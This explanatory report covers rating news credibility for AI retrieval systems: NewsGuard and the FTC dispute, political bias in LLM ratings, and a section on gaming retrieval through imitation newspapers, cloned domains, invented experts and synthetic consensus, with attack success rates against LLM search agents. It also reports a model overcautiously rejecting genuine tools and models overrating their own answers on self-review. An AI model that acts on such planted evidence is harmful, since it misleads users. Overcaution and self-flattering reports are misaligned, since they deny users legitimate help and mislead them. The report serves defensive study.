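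The article may also overstate how much AI companies use the ratings. Skibinski said AI companies do not license NewsGuard's data on American news sites and use only its product covering Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Anthropic and Microsoft said they do not train models on NewsGuard's data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not answer.

### Research on the gap

Researchers have confirmed part of the critics' first charge. Their study of NewsGuard's ratings in nine countries, as described by ScienceBlog, found that American sources score lower than those elsewhere, with right-leaning American sources scoring especially low. The researchers attributed this to the criteria rather than ideology, because small, highly partisan sites often lack editorial practices that earn points. But NewsGuard also judges whether each site meets the criteria, so this explanation can't rule out that it applies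 them unevenly.

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues got around that problem by replacing the expert raters with ordinary people in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They followed 9,000 Twitter users who had shared either a pro-Trump or a pro-Biden hashtag in October 2020. By the following summer, Twitter had suspended the pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often. These users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. This difference in sharing remained when the researchers used quality ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and even when they used only Republicans' ratings. Conservatism also correlated with sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

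Republican raters have no obvious motive to mark down sites that Republicans like, so this is good evidence that at least some of the gap reflects the sites themselves. But the study measured what people shared, and a few popular bad sites could account for much of that. It does not establish that the average conservative outlet is less accurate, or that NewsGuard's penalties are the right size. It shows that we should expect unequal suspensions even from neutral enforcement, but not that Twitter enforced its rules fairly.

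Ratings from a politically balanced group of ordinary people could also replace expert ones. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans how much they trusted 60 sites, which were mainstream, highly partisan or known for fabricated stories. Democrats saw a bigger difference between mainstream and other sites than Republicans did, mostly because Republicans trusted mainstream sites less. With the two parties weighted equally, all but one of the mainstream sites still scored higher than every site in the other two groups. These balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

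This answers the complaint that only a liberal elite could produce such a ranking. But crowd ratings would work poorly for newsletters. When Pennycook and Rand dropped ratings from people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sites from bad, so much of its accuracy came from distrust of unfamiliar names. A crowd would likely also distrust a hydrologist who writes about a town's water, because almost nobody has heard of them.

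A different proposal requires no opinions about an outlet, only data on who visits it. Saumya Bhadani and colleagues, in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2022), combined the browsing records of 6,890 Americans with NewsGuard's scores. Sites with politically mixed audiences tended to score higher. Their measure of mixture is the variance of visitors' party identification:

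diversity = average of (visitor's position − average position)²

On a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican), a site whose visitors are half 1s and half 7s has a diversity of 9. A site whose visitors are all 7s has a diversity of 0, as does a site whose visitors are all 4s (moderates). When the researchers added audience diversity to a program that recommends websites, the recommendations became more trustworthy without losing much relevance.

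The measure treats the parties symmetrically, which removes one way to favour a side. But it still depends on NewsGuard's scores, because they are the evidence that audience diversity indicates quality. Someone who rejects those scores has no reason to accept the measure. It would also penalise a newspaper in a town where nearly everyone votes the same way, however accurate its reporting. A new newsletter may have too few visitors to measure.

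### The models' own leaning

Dropping outside ratings doesn't make a retrieval system neutral, because the language model itself favours some outlets over others. In *Accuracy and political bias of news source credibility ratings by large language models* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate news sites. The average correlation was 0.79 between the models' ratings but only 0.50 between the models' ratings and those of human experts. All nine models showed a liberal bias in their default settings. Telling a model to act as a supporter of one party strongly shifted its ratings in favour of outlets aligned with that party.

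Agreement among the models does not rule out political bias, since they probably learned from much of the same text. Averaging several models' ratings would reduce random errors but would not remove a political leaning they share.

Edoardo Loru and colleagues compared six models with NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and ordinary readers in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025). The models' verdicts often matched the experts', but the researchers also found political asymmetries. They argue that the models rely on associations between words and reliability instead of weighing the evidence as a person would. If so, it would be hard to trace why a model applies its standards unevenly, because it can give a sensible justification that played no part in its rating. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies, so the size of the bias may have changed.

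NewsGuard at least publishes its criteria and its reasons for each rating, which allowed the Free Beacon to challenge one. If a model treats an outlet as unreliable without disclosing this, the outlet has no published decision or reasons to challenge.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States the argument has become a legal dispute. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He later became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Also that November, Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told technology companies that NewsGuard belonged to a "censorship cartel".

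On May 20, 2025, the FTC demanded records from NewsGuard. According to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), the demand had 31 parts and covered nearly every document the company had produced since its founding in 2018, including reporters' notes and subscribers' identities. NewsGuard supplied more than 40,000 pages and objected to the rest.

The FTC was also reviewing a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. Its draft order of June 2025 barred the merged company from directing advertisers' money based on a publisher's political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax objected that the draft didn't cover NewsGuard. The final order, on September 26, also barred the company from directing money based on "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or judgements of how well a publisher follows journalistic norms. NewsGuard says this effectively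 prohibits Omnicom from using its ratings.

Under that wording, a judgement that an outlet publishes false stories counts as a political opinion, however fairly the rater reached it. The order applies to advertising rather than AI, but a regulator who took the same approach to retrieval systems could object to any publisher rating.

NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the FTC violated the First Amendment by retaliating against journalism, and the Fourth by demanding records. The complaint also says that NewsGuard has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites, too small a share to justify an antitrust investigation. Foretek (2026) reports in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* that the FTC denied retaliating, described its inquiry as one into collusion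 in digital advertising, and said that NewsGuard had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks.

The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC refused in March to cancel its demand. On April 16 the FTC withdrew it, saying a settlement with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis had made the records unnecessary. The settlement bars those companies from directing money according to the same kinds of judgement unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to, and the FTC called its terms materially identical to Omnicom's. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had widened the campaign against the company.

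Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction. NewsGuard's lawyer said the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. NewsGuard may ask again, but it appealed at once. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer at a hearing in October 2026 about what harm the investigation and the merger order had caused. No ruling had appeared by early December.

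A victory for either side would be weak evidence about whether the ratings are biased. NewsGuard argues that the First Amendment would protect its ratings even if they were biased, so it could win without proving them fair. A New York court reasoned similarly in 2025 when it dismissed a defamation suit by the left-leaning site Consortium News and held that NewsGuard's ratings of the site were protected opinion. That suit shows that the left also complains about the ratings, but complaints from both left and right don't prove balance, because a rater can treat one side unfairly while the other simply dislikes its fair ratings.

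### The FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy

In a second initiative, the FTC published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July 2026, on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to companies that market AI. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft targets companies that steer their systems' outputs towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of what users request or reasonably expect. The draft follows an executive order that directed the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws requiring changes to truthful AI outputs.

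The FTC's draft policy assumes that users expect truth and accuracy from an AI system unless told otherwise. A company could comply by telling users repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts other objectives first, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the draft. It argued that the draft would make the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, which the group considers a viewpoint-based restriction on speech. Sayyed (2026), in comments hosted by the think tank TechFreedom, criticised other parts of the draft but agreed that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception. Comments closed on July 31, and the statement still appeared to be a draft in early December.

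A developer who secretly marked outlets down for their opinions would be an obvious target of such a policy. One who marked them down for inaccuracy would have a good defence, since users are supposed to expect that. However, the Omnicom order gives reason to doubt that the FTC would accept the distinction. Publishing the source weights and the reasons for them would reduce the risk and let outsiders check for uneven application, which both sides now argue about using anecdotes.

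### Authors, claims and the choice of evidence

Rating authors instead of publishers would probably make accusations of political bias more personal. Political donations are public in the United States, so critics could compare the average scores of writers who gave to each party, much as the Free Beacon counted donations by NewsGuard's staff. A gap could come from the writers' errors or from fact-checkers who examined one side's doubtful claims and the other side's ordinary ones. Checking a random sample of each writer's claims would fix that selection problem, but people could still disagree about the verdicts.

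Judging claims gives people something more specific to argue about. In the dispute over voter registration, NewsGuard relied on a software company's spokesman, and the Free Beacon relied on web pages from the organisation that said it had worked with the company. A third person could read both sources and decide what they establish, which nobody can do with only the difference between ratings of 91 and 66.

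Political bias is harder to rule out for some claims. Among the items NewsGuard counted against Newsmax was an interview in which a public safety consultant discussed the killing of Renée Good in Minneapolis. The consultant concluded from video that she had been "accelerating directly toward" an immigration agent. NewsGuard treated this as misleading because analyses by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* contradicted it. A reader who distrusts those newspapers will think the verdict depends on trusting one set of outlets over another. The newspapers' analyses may well be better, but a system would have to examine the video to show that, not just cite the newspapers.

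Politically mixed panels can help, and Ad Fontes already has analysts from the left, centre and right score each article. A developer could ask such a panel to pick 100 accurate articles from each side, then count how many the system's source weights push out of the results. If the weights removed 10 from the left and 25 from the right, they would be excluding more good material from the right, whatever the reason for the scores. The panel would tend to choose articles whose accuracy nobody disputes, so the test could miss bias on the most divisive subjects.

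Such a panel would find most of the questions about the town's water easy. People of either party could read the sampling record and agree on whether the utility had tested the burnt district. They might disagree about whether the legal limit for benzene is strict enough, partly because they disagree about regulation. An answer to that question would depend less on politics if it gave the measured level, the limit and the hydrologist's objection instead of a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

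## How can the signals be gamed?

Someone who wants to influence an AI system's answers can imitate the kinds of source the system trusts. People who argue about whether a rating is fair overlook this problem when they assume that the source is what it appears to be. Some signals are much easier to fake than others. An author's name is free to invent and a web address costs a few dollars, but an independent laboratory's test records are very hard to fake.

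Suppose a company that sells water filters wants people to think the local tap water is unsafe. It could launch its own newspaper, invent a hydrologist, or put the same warning on several sites. The town's water utility could use the same methods to make the water look safe.

### Imitation newspapers

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, ChatGPT told NPR that a Michigan candidate had the "most detailed published affordability plan" in the race, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Beacon had published 16 stories, all about that candidate. It was one of ten sites posing as local news that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. The ten sites belonged to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight identified. NPR could not find out who ran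 them.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR asked 37 questions and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Gemini never cited it, although Gemini declined to answer seven times, and the network did not appear on Google's first page of results. Google said it had acted on a policy violation and that its AI features rely on its search rankings, so its spam controls may have protected Gemini too. OpenAI said it acts on reported problems, but when NPR then repeated one question five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

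The clearest signs that the sites had a common operator were outside the articles. Someone set up all 37 sites on September 15 and registered all but one within eight minutes. A system with access to registration data could have treated them as one publisher. Checking claims would have helped less. Most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as voting records, and a site can mislead readers about its independence even if all its statements are true.

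NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on a wider set of "pink slime" sites, which are partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results, which NewsGuard's analysts published in *Politico* in September 2026. The analysts asked about candidates and issues that 12 such sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and in 7.7% of answers these were the only sources cited in the text. The share of answers citing at least one site ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, these rates equal 7 and 17 answers out of 24, so small differences between chatbots mean little.

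The 48.2% figure does not apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard chose subjects that the sites had covered. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But the choice of questions can't explain the audit's most worrying result, which is that only one of the 168 answers told the user that a cited site was partisan.

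The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggest this is because the left-leaning sites published much more often. If they are right, an operator could gain influence just by publishing more.

A new site that attracts chatbots is not necessarily a fraud. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI agents and openly designed for chatbots to use. In the *Washington Post*'s tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of election answers and Copilot in 75%. A rule that rejected every new site written for chatbots would exclude both the Ballot Brief and the Beacon.

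A fake news site now takes very little time or money to make. In The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026), the operator of a fake newspaper called the South Florida Standard showed a reporter how an AI assistant could build one in 15 minutes on a $10 domain. He had made 17 such sites, with more than 3,500 pages in total, but admitted that search engines could distinguish them from real newspapers and that they did not rank well. The main difficulty is therefore getting the pages into search results. That is probably easier for a question about one House race or one town's water, because few other pages compete.

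Readers can detect some imitation local news sites by returning to them. In a study described by Columbia Journalism Review, people who used partisan local sites over time complained about stale homepages and missing coverage of important local events. Some also noticed missing bylines and odd references to local geography. A retrieval system will miss most of these signs if it reads only one article from the site.

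### Cloned and lapsed domains

A cloned site copies a real outlet's design and uses an address similar to the outlet's. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that it linked to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign whose sites imitated the *Washington Post*, Fox News and other outlets. Cloning is a weak attack on a system that looks up ratings by exact domain, because the clone has no rating. It is more dangerous to a system that relies on a language model's preferences, because the model may recognise the newspaper's name in the address but miss that the address ends differently.

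Names can mislead even when nobody copies a design. Novaknown notes that the Alaska Independent, run by American Independent Media, has no connection with the similarly named Juneau Independent. An exact address would distinguish the two sites, but a system that matched publishers by name could assign one site's record to the other.

A lapsed domain causes the opposite problem, because the address is genuine but the publisher has changed. *Wired* reported in January 2024 that a Serbian entrepreneur had bought the domain of The Hairpin, a women's site that closed in 2018, and filled it with AI-written articles. Nieman Lab's *AI-generated news sites spout viral slop from forgotten URLs* describes a wider trade in such content and cites a NewsGuard count of nearly 1,300 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages.

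Matching the exact domain doesn't help when a site has been sold, and the buyer is paying partly for the old site's reputation. Links to the former publisher still raise the site's PageRank, and any stored rating still matches the address. Weighting recent articles more heavily would eventually correct the rating, but only once the new owner had published enough of them. A safer rule would suspend the old rating when ownership changes, or when a site goes silent for months and returns with different subjects and writers. Honest sales would also trigger this rule, so the system should treat the site as unrated rather than unreliable.

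### Invented experts and bylines

The South Florida Standard used AI to invent its staff, including their photographs and biographies. Its editor, Sofia Delgado, was described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The Florida Trib found that most of the staff had no professional history outside the site, only a few social media profiles from early 2026 with no posts or followers. Much of their reporting seems to have come from a real outlet, Florida Politics. A professor who examined the site's source code connected it to two other sites and was "99% confident" that all three had the same operator.

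Real publications can be fooled as well. Nieman Lab reports that *Wired* and *Business Insider* retracted stories, apparently written with AI, that were credited to a fictitious journalist. Before the retractions, those articles would have given the invented writer the published record that a retrieval system might look for. Judging authors by where they have published is only as reliable as the editors who accepted their work.

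An invented institution can also gain a real person's endorsement. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), a 21-year-old graduate was behind Median, a polling firm whose bogus survey put the mayor of Los Angeles nearly 12 points ahead. The mayor cited the poll in a post as a sign of momentum, then deleted the post after the survey was exposed. A retrieval system that counted her post as corroboration would have treated the poll as more credible, even though the post added no evidence.

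A writer with no traceable work elsewhere is more likely to be invented, but that alone is a poor reason to reject them. Suppose that 5 in 100 bylines on small local sites are invented, and that 90% of the invented writers and 20% of the real ones have no traceable work elsewhere. Checking 100 bylines would then flag 4.5 invented writers and 19 real ones on average, so only about 19% of the flagged writers would be invented. The system should therefore give flagged writers no credit for expertise, but still consider what they wrote.

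Stolen identities need a different check, because the real person has a record. Nieman Lab mentions a local site that published AI-generated stories under the names of real reporters. To detect the theft, a system would need confirmation from the reporter or their employer, such as a link to the article from either one's website.

### Synthetic consensus

Someone who controls several pages can make them agree and so deceive a system that looks for corroboration. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a test called SearchGEO. It has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, most of which lead to a recommendation of a product or service. Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with real search results and six times with fake pages promoting an attacker's choice in place of one or three of the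 top results. This gave 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's choice.

| What the attacker faked | Results replaced | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text posing as evidence | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search summary that its page does not support | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
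| Forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority and consensus, joined by citations | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The forged-authority attack used a single page that looked institutional and listed invented credentials. The synthetic-consensus attack used pages posing as different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, which agreed without citing one another. In the third attack, a review cited the institution and a forum post cited both. All three attacks mislead the model with false evidence rather than instructions, so training it to ignore instructions in web pages does not stop them.

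Overall, the attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time on average, ranging from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. To find out what made the attacks work, Chen and colleagues varied the number of fake pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. Synthetic consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a page from one forged institution or moving the fake pages up or down the results made almost no difference.

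Schuster and colleagues found strong effects from simple repetition, but in smaller models. Removing duplicates would not catch SearchGEO's fake pages, because their names and wording differ. Such pages should still count as a single source, and that source should count for less than an ordinary one if the pages' owner intends to deceive.

Counting only outright recommendations understates the effect. Chen and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal. When the attack with citations failed, the answer still moved by at least 0.3 in 15.0% of cases. When hidden instructions failed, as they almost always did, the answer moved that far in 2.5% of cases, so some of these shifts are probably ordinary variation between answers.

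The success rates apply only when the search engine retrieves the fake pages, which the study assumes it does. If that happened in only 10% of relevant searches, an average success rate of 37.2% would fall to 3.7%. The study may also understate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker controls no real high-authority domain. This leaves out paid pages on trusted sites, which might be more persuasive. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fake pages, graded the answers and was one of the models tested, although Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its grades on a sample.

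The two most resistant models seem to have avoided the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged pages as possibly coordinated and used the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini, against which 0.8% of attacks succeeded, searched less and appears to have relied more on what it learned in training, which would be little help with a question about a town's water after a recent fire.

Suspicion can also lead a model to reject genuine information. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases, even though all the search results were genuine. GPT-5.4-mini did not make this mistake, but when given a synthetic consensus it recommended an invented add-on in all 10 cases. Claude did not wrongly reject any of 11 other legitimate tools, so the problem may be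 specific to OpenClaw. In the town's water case, a similar error would be to dismiss the hydrologist and the anonymous writer as a coordinated campaign because they happen to agree.

Telling a model to be careful helps only partly. A prompt about checking and comparing sources reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Running Gemini in OpenClaw's default setup made it 31.8 percentage points more vulnerable to forged authority. Asking a model to review its own answer is also unreliable. On consumer technology questions where the attack had succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, while an outside model rated them at 0.30. Chen and colleagues recommend checking where pages come from and whether their citations lead back to one origin. Copy detection can help with this, but it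 may miss pages that have the same owner but different text.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model from the Latvian company Tilde, reports that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Few people seem to read them, and NewsGuard's explanation, reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), is that the network targets chatbots. In NewsGuard's March 2025 test, ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. Lawfare likewise argues that state outlets imitate legitimate media and pass stories between sites mainly so that AI models will absorb them.

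Later studies found that chatbots repeat disinformation much less often. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts, run from Manchester and Bern (UTS, 2025). Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. One of the researchers explains in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* that most of those references debunked the content, and that they were concentrated on subjects that major outlets had barely covered. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a larger automated audit, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and that when they do present the Kremlin's version, they question it more than half the time.

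Gaps in coverage, known as data voids, can explain why many of these results seem to conflict. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Suppose 2% of users' questions fall into such gaps and produce false claims 70% of the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time. The overall rate would be 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 5%, or 6.3%. A user could therefore face a high risk of false claims on a few questions even though the overall rate is low.

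How often assistants cite sources tied to hostile states can also depend on language. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Because the rate did not rise before the election, the researchers attributed the gap mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. An answer can cite a source without repeating its claims, but a test in English alone would have missed most of this exposure.

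Other Russian material does reach chatbots. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study in which the British think tank Demos collected about 3,000 answers from five models on claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported the claims and 52% rebutted them. Chatbots can also fail on breaking news. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate that had appeared two weeks before the election.

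None of this shows that the Pravda network has changed what models learn in training. There is better evidence that it affects answers through search, especially when reliable pages are scarce. NPR describes a working paper with the same finding, and reports that fact-checks can greatly improve answers once they enter a model's training data. Tilde still excluded the network's domains from its data, a sensible precaution because this removes little useful material.

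A low credibility weight can't fix a data void. If every page on a subject comes from the same kind of poor source, multiplying their scores by 0.30 leaves their order unchanged, and the model still receives the top few pages. The system has to be able to answer that it found no reliable source. GDI proposes a constantly updated list of sites to exclude. That would catch known networks, but it could miss new sites such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, which was only five weeks old when NPR found ChatGPT citing it.

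### Secrecy and accountability

Once credibility weights are published, attackers can see which kind of source is worth imitating. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, a false page with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.27 if it is labeled AI-generated and 0.81 if it has a forged government label. The hydrologist's blog post, with the same similarity, scores 0.45. The weights therefore give the forgery nearly twice the score of a post it would otherwise tie with.

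Some criteria are much easier to fake than others. NewsGuard gives 25 of its 100 points for naming a site's owner, editors and writers and for labelling advertisements. The South Florida Standard listed a full set of invented writers with biographies. NewsGuard's analysts can investigate and phone the site, but software that awarded credit for a staff page would have given the site credit for these fake writers.

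Keeping the weights secret makes this harder, but attackers can learn a lot by asking a chatbot questions and seeing which sites it cites. The Ballot Brief's founder, who has no inside access, could count more than 680,000 references to his site by Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days. Secrecy hinders honest writers more. A hydrologist whose newsletter never appears in answers would not know whether the cause was a low score, a technical fault or a mistaken identity. Outsiders also could not check whether the weights favoured one political side.

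Chen and colleagues published their code, questions and overall results, but they share the fake pages in their attack data only with people who agree not to deploy them. A developer could divide information about credibility similarly, publishing the criteria, each source's score, the reasons for it and the results of bias tests. The developer could keep private the clues that connect sites to one operator, because an operator who knew them would remove them. Those clues will sometimes link unrelated sites, for example when they use the same web designer. If the system gives a site less weight because of such a link, the developer should still tell the site's owner that it has been linked to others and let the owner object.

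Disclosing signals is safest when they remain hard to fake after everyone knows about them. If the filter company knows that a system relies on water samples filed with the state regulator, it would still have to corrupt the regulator's records to game the system, but if it knows that the system relies on agreement among three websites, it needs only three websites.

### Attacks, costs and signs

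| Level | Attack | Cost to the attacker | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | A paid or user-written page on a trusted site | Free on open platforms; roughly $600 to more than $2,000 for a paid placement | A contributor or sponsor label; a section unlike the rest of the site |
| Publisher | An imitation newspaper | About $10 and 15 minutes, plus the work of getting it into search results | Shared registration times or code; coverage of only one person or cause |
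| Publisher | A cloned address | The price of a domain and a copied design | An address that does not exactly match the real outlet's |
| Publisher | A lapsed domain | More for a domain with a good reputation | A new owner, a gap in publication, or a sudden change of subjects and writers |
| Author | An invented expert | Almost nothing | No work outside linked sites; new and empty profiles |
| Author | A real person's stolen name | Almost nothing | No confirmation from the person or their employer |
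| Claim | Synthetic consensus | Several cheap sites with different text | A common operator; no page with evidence of its own |
| Claim | A chain of citations | The same, plus a forged institution | Every citation leads back to one page |

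## How can the levels be combined?

A retrieval system can combine the levels by starting with the average accuracy of writers on a platform, adjusting that figure for the publisher and then for the author, and finally weighing the evidence for the claim itself. Both adjustments use partial pooling, in which a source's own record counts for more as it grows.

### Records of different lengths

The simplest version treats the group's average as if it were a number of past claims:

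estimated accuracy = (average × *k* + correct claims) / (*k* + checked claims)

Here *k* is the number of claims that the average is worth. Suppose 70% of checked claims on a platform are correct and *k* is 10, so every writer starts with 7 correct claims out of 10:

| Writer's own record | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 10 | 0.70 |
| 9 of 10 correct | (7 + 9) / 20 | 0.80 |
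| 95 of 100 correct | (7 + 95) / 110 | 0.93 |

The formula lowers the short record from 90% to 80%, because ten claims are weak evidence, but barely changes the long one. A new writer who makes no mistakes reaches 80% after five checked claims and 90% after 20.

A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistics, illustrates the method with 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. The four players with the best starts got hits in 37% of their first 45 at-bats, but only 29% of their at-bats in the rest of the season. The three with the worst starts went from 18% to 29%. Most of the early difference was luck, and the average for all 18 players predicted each player's later results much better than his own early record did. Writers probably differ in accuracy more than professional players differ in batting, so a writer's own record should count for more than a player's.

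The hard part is choosing *k*. Li, Li and colleagues, in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, call this an open question and doubt that one value suits every source. If a developer has records for many writers, the spread of their accuracy gives an answer:

*k* = average × (1 − average) / variance − 1

A platform's average should count for less when its writers differ more in accuracy. If the average is 0.70, a *k* of 10 is appropriate when writers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. On the platform described earlier, half the posts come from specialists who are right 90% of the time and half from frauds who are right 30% of the time, so *k* would be only about 1.7. A writer there with 9 of 10 claims correct would get 0.86, even though the platform's average is 0.60.

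Ignoring sources with short records can make results less accurate. Li, Li and colleagues tested this on figures for city populations by dropping every source with less than 1% as many claims as the largest one. This discarded 21% of the claims, left 12% of the items with no claim, and increased the average error. Their own method keeps small sources but gives them less weight the more uncertain their reliability is. It avoids having to choose *k*, but it would also give little weight to an excellent writer with few posts.

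### From platform to publisher to author

Suppose the same platform hosts a newsletter with several contributors, and 36 of its 40 checked claims are correct. The newsletter's estimate is (7 + 36) / 50 = 0.86. Each contributor starts at 0.86, and one with 9 of 10 claims correct gets (8.6 + 9) / 20 = 0.88. The system should exclude a contributor's own claims from the newsletter's record when it calculates that contributor's score, or it will count them twice. In a one-person newsletter, the publisher and author are the same, so the system needs only one of the two steps.

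The same method can estimate an author's reliability in one subject partly from their record in another. The hydrologist in the earlier example was right on 76 of 80 claims about river flow but only 14 of 20 about drinking water. If the system counts the river-flow record as ten claims, 9.5 of them correct, the estimate for drinking water is (9.5 + 14) / 30 = 0.78. This gives the hydrologist some credit for general care without treating river flow and drinking water as one subject.

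Partial pooling gives poor estimates if the group is badly chosen. A platform's average comes mostly from established writers, but a new account may belong to someone who created it to deceive. If new accounts start at a platform average of 0.70, each one that makes a claim multiplies the claim's odds by 2.33 (0.7 / 0.3). One person with ten accounts that the system treats as independent could then raise even odds to about 4,800 to 1. New accounts should instead start from the average for other new accounts, and accounts with signs of a common operator should count as one source.

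### Solving the water example

The system can now estimate whether the town's water is safe. As before, assume that both answers start out equally likely and that the utility is right 90% of the time, so its notice multiplies the odds of "safe" by 9.

The newspaper's story repeats the notice and adds no tests of its own, so it multiplies the odds by 1.

The anonymous writer has no record and gets the platform's 0.70, for odds of 2.33. But there may be a 50% chance that the warning came from the hydrologist's post. Counting it as half a source reduces its odds to 2.33^0.5, or about 1.53. The calculation is then:

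odds that the water is safe = 9 / (hydrologist's odds × 1.53)

| Hydrologist's record on drinking water | Estimated accuracy | Hydrologist's odds | Odds of "safe" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 2.33 | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| 9 of 10 correct | 0.80 | 4 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 95 of 100 correct | 0.93 | 12.75 | 0.46 to 1 | 32% |

Which answer is more likely depends on the hydrologist's record. Mistaking the newspaper for an independent source would matter almost as much. If the system assumed that the newspaper was independent and right 80% of the time, the probability in the middle row would rise from 60% to 85%.

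None of these results justifies a plain answer of "safe". Even with a 90% chance that the water is safe, a resident should buy bottled water if drinking contaminated water would be more than nine times as bad as buying bottles needlessly.

The last step is to check the claim the dispute depends on. The hydrologist says the utility took no samples in the burnt district, and the state regulator may hold the sampling record. If the record lists clean samples from that district, the hydrologist's objection fails and the hydrologist's odds drop to 1, as do the anonymous writer's if both relied on the same argument. The probability of "safe" then rises to at least 90%. If the record lists no samples there, the utility's notice is not evidence about that district, however accurate the utility usually is.

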